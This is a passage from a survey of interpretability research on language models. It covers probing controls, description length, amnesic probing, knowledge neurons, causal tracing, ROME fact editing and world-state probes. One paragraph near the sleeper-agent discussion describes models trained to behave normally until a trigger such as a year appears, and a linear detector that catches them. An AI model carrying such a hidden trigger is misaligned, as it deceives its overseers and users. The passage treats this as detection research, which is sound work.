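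Probing can still be useful, but the question becomes how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues called for a precise definition of this ease, and their own measurements show why it matters. They compared BERT with fastText's static word vectors in 11 languages. In theory, a static vector cannot provide more information than BERT's hidden state, since the word can be recovered from the hidden state. Yet in six of the languages, the probe on BERT did no better at identifying parts of speech than the probe on fastText. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. With limited training data, the probe failed to extract information that BERT's hidden state must have contained.

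BERT did better on grammatical dependency labels, which depend more on context. Its largest advantage was in English, where it supplied 0.55 bits more information than fastText, or about 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract information from hidden states. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a text, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct tag, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that tag, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is close to 1.

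Bob also needs the probe, and a probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits to send. The description length counts both costs. In one version, the online code, Alice never sends the probe at all. She sends a small batch of tags without using a probe, and then she and Bob each train an identical probe on that batch. She uses it to encode the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

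L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

Here K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the size of the first batch, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches assigns to the tags in the next batch.

Suppose there are eight words, each tagged as a noun or a verb, and Alice sends two tags, then two more, then the last four. Without a probe, every tag costs 1 bit, or 8 bits in all. If the tags are real, the probe soon finds the pattern. Say it gives the correct tags a probability of 0.8 in the second batch and 0.95 in the third. If the tags are random, it may still be guessing in the second batch, at 0.5, and reach 0.8 only in the third, when it has seen more of the words. The costs are:

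- Real tags: 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.07 = 2.9 bits
- Random tags: 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.32 = 5.3 bits

In the third batch, both probes rank the correct tag first every time, so both have an accuracy of 100 per cent. Only the description length shows that the random tags were harder to learn.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, which has 950,028 training words and 45 tags. Without a probe, encoding the tags takes 950,028 × log₂ 45 bits, or about 5,095 kilobits of 1,024 bits each. With the first layer of ELMo and a large multilayer probe, the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for random ones. The probe's accuracy differed much less, at 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 per cent for the random ones.

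On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 per cent) than for the real ones (93.7 per cent), because a random tag depends only on the word, while the correct tag for "love" also depends on the sentence. But the random tags again had the longer code, 302 kilobits compared with 173. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the probe's random starting point could change which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but their description lengths remained clearly different.

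The same method separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. These are results for two of Tenney and colleagues' tasks, with ELMo's first layer and an untrained layer on top of the same word vectors:

| Task | Measure | Word vectors | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| | Online code (kilobits) | 462 | 294 | 192 |
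| Semantic roles | Accuracy (%) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| | Online code (kilobits) | 381 | 365 | 212 |

Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words provides more than half of the saving in description length for parts of speech but almost none for semantic roles, so good results on roles are better evidence that ELMo's layers learned something. However, description length depends on the type of probe and on the data.

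### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a property that is easy to decode from a model must have been learned because the model's task required it. They used small networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks were trained on about 70,000 pairs, selected from the training data, in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with the task because it never varied. Other networks were trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, and both groups were then probed for tense.

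One design reads a sentence in both directions and averages the results. A probe for tense scored 82.8 per cent on this design when tense was useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it varied, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Across four designs, the two scores differed by at most two points. Memorising individual words can't explain the scores, because the researchers kept the verbs in the probe's training data out of its test data.

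Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the averaging network's scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. The automatic method for detecting tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89 per cent of the time, so the selection probably included some sentences in the present tense.

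An artificial task avoided that problem. The networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the hidden states well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, even though they performed the task equally well, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to retain irrelevant details.

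These findings are harder to apply to BERT, which was not among the models tested. BERT's task is to fill in any missing word, and almost any property of a sentence helps to predict some of them.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Belinkov quotes early probing studies that took a low score to mean that the hidden state did not represent the property, or did not represent it in a usable way. But a probe can fail because it is the wrong kind of probe. Suppose that one number in a hidden state is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and a second number encodes the verb in the same way. The subject and verb agree when the two numbers are equal. If we plot the four combinations, they form the corners of a square, with the two cases of agreement at opposite corners. No straight line can separate those two corners from the other two, so a linear probe gets at most three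 of the four combinations right. A small multilayer probe can get all four right.

A multilayer probe's failure is somewhat better evidence that information is absent than a linear probe's, though the probe may have been trained on too little data or on the wrong layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes this check. Where its linear probes scored low, adding a layer to the probe did not improve the scores and generally lowered them slightly, in one case from 0.560 to 0.525.

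Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report a probe that failed on hidden states with useful content. They had two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions by writing out their reasoning. Then they inserted single hidden states from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Only some of these states led to the correct answer, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict which ones would.

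The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen's average over 25 tasks was 0.80, but its score on a task about judging causes was only 0.52. For this task, the researchers also calculated a direction for each question by subtracting half of the average unsuccessful state from the average successful one. Yet when they turned Qwen's hidden state in that direction, its accuracy on the task rose from 56 to 86 per cent.

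The two results are compatible. The researchers computed a separate direction for every question and already knew which states had led to the correct answer, whereas the probe applied a single rule to the whole task. Averaging the directions over a task generally brought no improvement. The probe's failure is therefore evidence against a shared linear pattern, but the states still contained information that could change the answer.

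### Two controls with opposite results

The claim that only the probe can learn a control task also ran into trouble. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the separate probe with a trained prompt, much like Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt. Its adjustable vectors stand before a sentence and lead GPT-2 to produce the right label for a given word. Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tags, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

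| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The trained prompt ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity, because it is the best at learning random tags. It ranks best when judged by the untrained-network baseline, because its accuracy on a random GPT-2 is only 13.1 per cent, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always choosing the most common tag.

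Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that the probe alone learns the random tags. If that were true, the probe would learn them equally well from any hidden states, but all three methods did much worse on random tags when GPT-2 was untrained. Accuracy on a control task therefore also depends on the hidden states, presumably because words are easier to tell apart in those of a trained model.

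They concluded that the trained prompt learns little by itself and is the better probe. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The prompt has to act through GPT-2's layers, so random layers may prevent it from learning anything, a possibility the researchers considered. In the trained GPT-2, the same prompt learned random tags for most words. A low score on an untrained network therefore doesn't show how much a prompt can learn in a trained one.

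### Belinkov's review and later practice

Belinkov's 2021 review compared several competing proposals. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed replacing control tasks with a comparison between a hidden state and a reduced version of it, such as the word's static vector. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. He also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to assign random labels to whole sentences.

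Belinkov's advice depends on what the researcher wants to know. A study of how easily a probe can extract a property should measure the probe's complexity. A study of whether the model uses the property needs an intervention, such as amnesic probing. For properties of sentences, researchers can build control datasets like the one with a single tense. They should also set an upper bound, for example by measuring human performance or training a dedicated model for the task. He thought probes could support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but that absolute claims about the quality of a model's hidden states were hard to justify.

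Researchers still use these controls, sometimes in a weaker form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the original design. It tracks 12 properties through the training of two GPT-style models and reports selectivity instead of accuracy. Its controls for properties of word pairs, such as how likely one word is to follow another, assign each distinct pair its own random value.

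*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) instead shuffled the labels of individual examples. Its probes predicted which of three "evidence states" a model was in, and scored between 69 and 91 per cent on 13 models. With shuffled labels, they averaged 33.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. This rules out some errors, such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it can't rule out that the probes memorised which label goes with each word. Shuffling gives the same word different labels in different examples, so even a probe that relied entirely on word identity would fall to chance.

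A good control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, the likely shortcut was a state's position, because states from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often. They therefore trained one control probe on random labels that were the same for every state at a given position, and another on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes for Llama averaged 0.84, and the control probes 0.62 and 0.55, so position explains only part of the result.

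*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses a different shortcut, the wording of the input. It trains a classifier on short strings of letters from the text, without any hidden states, to see how far surface wording alone can predict the label. The following table covers the main controls:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random label for each word | The probe could have done as well by memorising words | Other shortcuts, such as position |
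| Labels shuffled between examples | Leaked test data, or a score due only to common labels | Memorised words and other consistent clues |
| An untrained network | The network's design and input vectors are enough | Which property of the trained network matters |
| Description length | The score required a very complex probe or a great deal of data | Whether the model uses the property |
| Training data in which the property never varies | The property is decodable only because the task needs it | Why the model encodes it |
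| A classifier that sees only the text | Surface wording is enough | Subtler patterns in the text |

Some researchers also use controls to argue that information is missing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes on one of a model's internal vectors to predict the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was below 10 points, which the paper cites as evidence that this vector contains nothing specific to the answer. The control's random answers were spread evenly over four options, but 71 of the real answers were "A", so always choosing "A" would give a selectivity of about 12 points. The probes therefore found almost nothing. But 191 questions are very few for training a probe, and a larger set might give a different result.

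In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of inference from a low score an inappropriate use of probing. They also warn against very flexible probes, citing a 2025 finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a random network appear to carry out a chosen computation. They recommend, among other things, reporting control tasks, preferring simple probes, repeating the analysis with different random starting points, and testing separately whether the model uses the information.

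That separate test matters less when the goal is only to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the text. A simple linear detector recognised the triggered cases with an AUROC of over 0.99, although it was built from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector can be useful even if the model never uses the direction it measures, as long as triggered and normal cases still differ along that direction where people rely on the detector.

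## Changing hidden states to see what the model uses and where facts are stored, 2020 to 2026

Controls can make a probe's score more trustworthy, but they don't show whether the language model uses the information. To find out, researchers change a hidden state, let the model finish its computation and compare the new output with the old one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early case with an LSTM, an older kind of language model. Researchers trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Where the model had failed, they shifted its internal numbers in the direction the probe indicated, and its accuracy improved.

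### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's hidden states in *Amnesic Probing*. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once its hidden states no longer reveal parts of speech.

A linear probe with two labels bases its decision on a single direction in the space of hidden states. Call this direction w and give it length 1. Subtracting the part of a hidden state h that lies along w gives

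h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), then w · h = 2.6 and h′ = (1.44, −1.08), so w · h′ = 0. The dot product becomes zero for every other hidden state too, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. The vectors whose dot product with w is zero form the probe's null space, so this operation is called null-space projection.

A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the operation:

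1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project all the hidden states onto its null space.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does at most one point better than always giving the most common label.

BERT's output layer then predicts words from what remains. Because any deletion can lower accuracy, the researchers also tested the effect of removing the same number of random directions. As a second control, they supplied the correct labels for the removed property as extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

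The table shows results for the last layer of the smaller BERT. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got 94 per cent of them right before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words right, random removal | Words right, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
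| Dependency labels | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence that the model uses a property is clearest for the 12 parts of speech. Removing the directions that encode them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence because the procedure deleted nearly the whole hidden state.

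By contrast, a probe could decode phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property was close to zero. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that a probe could decode and the model's next step apparently didn't use.

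Removing information about 12 parts of speech from BERT's hidden states reduced its accuracy at filling gaps from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while removing random information reduced it only to 54.6. The drop was much larger for determiners such as "the" (from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent) than for nouns (from 42.9 to 34.3). In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. When BERT was predicting masked words, removing part-of-speech information harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode that information accurately only towards the end of the network. A property may therefore matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode, which is another reason to doubt that probe scores alone can reveal a pipeline inside BERT.

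### When removal hits the wrong target

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that null-space projection can damage information that has nothing to do with the property. An invented example shows how. A hidden state has two numbers. The first is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one, and the second is positive for the past tense and negative for the present. The model uses only the second number, to choose a tense. It meets four kinds of sentence:

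- plural, past: (1, 1)
- plural, present: (3, −1)
- singular, past: (−3, 1)
- singular, present: (−1, −1)

A probe for plural subjects could always be right using the first number alone. But Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap on both sides. The closest states lie 1 unit from the boundary if the probe uses only the first number, and 1.41 units away if it weights both equally, so it uses both. Projecting the states onto the probe's null space turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and the other two states into (2, −2) and (−2, 2).

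The model has now lost the tense of two sentences, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using the subject's number. The subject's number also remains decodable in the other two sentences. Giving the labels back would not expose the mistake, because adding 1 to the second number for plural subjects and subtracting 1 for singular ones makes its sign match the correct tense in all four sentences.

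Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and was trained not to rely on the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Removing the concept should have had no effect, but whenever it was correlated with the correct answers in the data, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa rather than the original BERT, and the researchers describe amnesic probing without its random-direction control. That control might not have caught the error, though, because random directions are less likely to remove information the task needs.

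A replication found a more basic problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments and also tried two more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average hidden state for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels and removes the resulting direction. It needs one direction per label, 45 instead of 765 for the detailed parts of speech. LEACE removes just as few and comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. These are the percentages of words that BERT still got right:

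| Property | Repeated projection | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With repeated projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two results don't show that BERT uses the properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in every case. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. The order also changes, and detailed parts of speech now matter more than dependency labels.

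In the invented example, mean projection correctly removes only the first number, because the average plural state is (2, 0) and the average singular state is (−2, 0). But if three-quarters of the plural sentences were in the past tense, the plural average would be (1.5, 0.5), and the method would also remove some information about tense. More precise removal therefore doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection.

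### Switching a property instead of deleting it

Researchers can also change a property to a different value, for example by making BERT's hidden state encode a plural subject instead of a singular one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys".

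They trained separate probes to check each intervention. Completeness C measures how fully the subject's number changed or disappeared, and S measures how well the number of the other noun survived. Both run from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability is

R = 2CS / (C + S)

In BERT's last layer, repeated null-space projection had a completeness of 0.33 and an S of 0.78, which gave it a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same trained probes but pushes the hidden state across their boundaries instead of onto them. It had a completeness of 1.00, an S of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. In layers 1 to 9, methods that can follow curved boundaries did better than AlterRep. No method was reliable in every layer.

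The low score for removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. They counted removal as complete only if the checking probe gave singular and plural equal probabilities. But every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the probe had never seen a hidden state without it. They suspect the problem lies in the very idea of a hidden state that lacks the property.

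BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6 per cent of the sentences, but nearly always chose the wrong one after AlterRep changed the subject's number in its hidden states. This predictable change in output is stronger evidence that BERT uses the information than a general loss of accuracy would be. At the last layer, though, the direction for a plural subject may be hard to distinguish from the direction that makes a plural verb likely. A change there could affect BERT's choice of verb without showing that BERT had worked out the subject's number.

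### Reading facts from every layer

LAMA's queries test only BERT's final answer. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) kept BERT frozen and trained a new output layer for each of its 12 layers to see where in the network the answers appear.

P@1 rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. But on T-REx, 18 per cent of the facts that BERT got right at some layer were missing from its final answers. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", for example, Philadelphia ranked first at layer 10 but 26th at the final layer.

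Some of the extra answers will be correct by luck because BERT gets twelve chances, as with the scores for at least one correct wording. Each new output layer also had about 24 million adjustable parameters, far more than a typical probe, and was trained on Wikipedia text.

Fine-tuning BERT for other tasks removed more answers. The extended version of *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) reports that BERT "forgot" 35 per cent of its facts when trained to rank search results and 53 per cent when trained to answer questions about a passage. "Forgot" may be too strong, since fine-tuning can also leave a fact in place but make it harder to read out.

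### Feed-forward layers as memories

The small network that each transformer layer applies after attention is called a feed-forward layer. These networks process every token separately and contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a memory:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

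Here x is a token's vector, each kᵢ is a "key", each vᵢ is a "value", and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds. If x = (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), the matches are 3, 1 and −2. Since f replaces the −2 with zero, the output is 3v₁ + v₂.

Geva and colleagues examined a GPT-style model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched it, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, such as "substitutes" at the end of a text, while many in the upper layers responded to topics, such as television shows.

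To interpret a value, the researchers passed it through the model's output layer and checked which word ranked highest. In the upper layers, this matched the word that followed the key's best-matching text in at most 3.5 per cent of cases, which is still far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

Comparing these layers to a memory can also make them seem simpler than they are, because they add hundreds of entries together rather than looking up one. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's pairs at once. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the word favoured by the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single value.

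The idea remains influential. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into interpretable features. The paper reports that the memories are nearly as interpretable and don't require training an extra network.

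### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the same idea to look for individual facts. The smaller BERT has 3,072 key-value pairs in each of its 12 layers. The researchers call the number that measures how well a key matches a neuron. For each neuron at the [MASK] position, they calculated how much it contributed to the correct answer:

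score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal value and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with the neuron's value. The formula adds up these changes as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value. If all else stays fixed, the score is P(w) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The researchers approximated the score in 20 steps.

They did this for several wordings of each fact, taken from ParaRel, and kept the high-scoring neurons that most wordings shared, to exclude neurons that respond to the wording. An average of 4.13 neurons remained per fact. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

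Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons that were merely very active changed it by 1 to 2 per cent. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 40 per cent would fall to about 28 per cent and might well remain the model's top answer. The result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected the neurons for their effect on this probability.

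Tests on text from the web provide more independent evidence. The neurons associated with the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 in a sentence about "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 in a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. So they seem to respond to the relation as well as to the two names.

Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts. For each chosen neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the stored value and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT then ranked the new answer first in 34.4 per cent of cases, and never did so when they changed random neurons instead. This shows that the chosen neurons are active when BERT answers the question. It is weaker evidence that those neurons held the old fact, since adding a large multiple of a word's vector to the stored value of any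 active neuron should make that word more likely.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed facts through GPT-2 XL, a GPT-style model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the hidden states.
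2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer "Seattle".
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the first run.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 70 per cent in the first run, 10 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. The noise lowered the probability by 60 points, and restoring the single state recovered 30 of them. That state must carry information that helps the model reach the answer.

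Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This effect in the middle layers was a new finding. Restoring states near the end of the network also had strong effects at the last token of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

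A restored state could help merely because later layers can use it to identify the building in the prompt. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored early states but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token as they were in the noisy run. The early states then lost their effect. Keeping the attention outputs from the noisy run instead made no comparable difference. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

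Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, which is compatible with the early effect that Meng and colleagues found at the subject's name. Dai and colleagues had searched only at the [MASK] position, and a property could be recalled at the name in the middle layers and reach the answer's position later.

### Rewriting one fact

If a feed-forward layer recalls the fact, changing that layer should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME. They treated the second matrix of the layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k for the subject into a value v. For the key, they averaged the layer's activity at the subject's last token over 50 random introductions. For the new value, they searched for a vector that made the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. In the simplest case,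 the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

This gives W′k = v, so the subject now leads to the new value. A key perpendicular to k gives the same output as before, and a key with half as much overlap with k gets half the change. The full method also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text, to limit damage to other facts.

On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the model gave the intended answer in 22.2 per cent of cases before editing and 99.8 per cent after editing with ROME. That result is weak evidence about where facts are stored, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder set of false statements, on which ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without spreading to other subjects. Edits made with competing methods either failed to carry over or spread to other subjects.

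Several later editing methods also assume that facts are stored in the early and middle feed-forward layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated causal tracing in a toy model before testing such methods on it. The first feed-forward layer again had the larger effect, but the model had only two layers, so this is modest confirmation.

### Where tracing and editing disagree

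Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where tracing locates a fact do not predict where an edit will work.

This can happen because every layer adds its output to the same running total. Suppose three layers add 2, 1 and 1 to the score for Seattle, and Paris has a score of 1.5. Switching off the first layer still leaves Seattle ahead, 2 to 1.5, although that layer contributed the most. Adding 5 to the score for Paris at any layer makes Paris win. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but the old answer may have come from other layers. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

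Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Switching these neurons off changed the probabilities of such words but had a limited effect on which word BERT chose. So the method located a rule of grammar about as easily as it had located facts.

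Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Their experiment shows that the search is not specific to facts, but it doesn't show that these layers store no knowledge, because a model could store facts and grammar in the same kind of place.

### Edits that do not spread

A stronger objection concerns ripple effects, the other facts that should change when one fact changes. Someone who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also conclude that it was now in France and that people there would pay in euros.

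Edited models often fail to apply a changed fact to related questions. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yao and colleagues in which one edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that his university is in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 90 per cent of reworded questions but only about 50 per cent of questions that needed this kind of further step.

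Niu and colleagues added two tests, and edits made with ROME failed both. First, a model edited to output that the capital of Canada is Rome should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada. Second, an edit that changes what a dentist treats should apply to "tooth pain" as well as "toothache".

These failures show that the edits changed something narrower than a belief, but they don't show that the original fact was stored as narrowly. The unedited model may know both that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States because its training text contained both statements, so an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. But the original facts may be narrow too, if a model has memorised the capital of a country and the country of a capital separately, as BERT may have done. An edit that works in only one direction would then match how the model stored the fact.

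### What "stored here" can mean

Researchers now look less for a single location and more for circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a computation. Barez and colleagues trace this approach from image classifiers to language models and still list knowledge editing among its possible uses for AI safety. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. A circuit for factual recall would have to include both the feed-forward layers that supply a property and the attention that carries it from the subject to the answer. ROME edits only the feed-forward layers.

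The claim that a model stores a fact in a certain place can therefore mean several things. For Wallat and colleagues, it means that a trained output layer can read the answer there. For Dai and colleagues, it means that switching off a few neurons makes the answer less likely. For Meng and colleagues, it means that restoring one state brings back much of the lost answer, or that rewriting one matrix replaces it. A place can pass one of these tests and fail another. The evidence from GPT-2 XL supports the claim that the middle feed-forward layers help turn the name of a subject into its properties, but not the stronger claim that each fact has its own entry, which someone could find, correct or delete without changing anything else.

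Dai and colleagues tried to erase birthplaces from BERT by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of the correct answer, rose from 1,450 to 2,996 for birthplaces and by only about 1 per cent for other relations. The edit was well targeted, but it only roughly halved the probability of the correct birthplace, which matters to anyone who wants a model to forget personal information.

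## Board positions and described situations, 2021 to 2026

Some facts stay the same throughout a text, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle, but many change, often without a sentence that states the change. If a chest contains only a key and you take the key, the chest is empty. Since 2021, researchers have looked for a record of such changes inside language models. They often call this record a world model, meaning an internal structure that represents the state of some domain and supports predictions about it.

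### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) fine-tuned two models, BART and T5, to continue two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts describe several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The others came from TextWorld, a program that generates simple text adventures. Both models have an encoder, which reads in both directions like BERT, and a decoder, which writes the continuation.

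They then froze the encoder and trained linear probes to predict the situation at the end of the text. For a beaker, the probe received the hidden states of the words that introduced it, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". If a later instruction empties the beaker, those words are out of date, so the probe can be right only if the hidden states reflect the later instruction. These are the percentages of beakers in Alchemy, and of objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld, for which everything was correct:

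| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Always giving the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probes did better than every baseline, but in Alchemy the lead was only about 11 points. The probe on T5 got the whole situation right in 14.3 per cent of the Alchemy texts and 53.8 per cent of the TextWorld ones. Most of the information came from T5's training on ordinary text, since the probe still got 74.1 per cent of the beakers right when T5 had not been fine-tuned on Alchemy.

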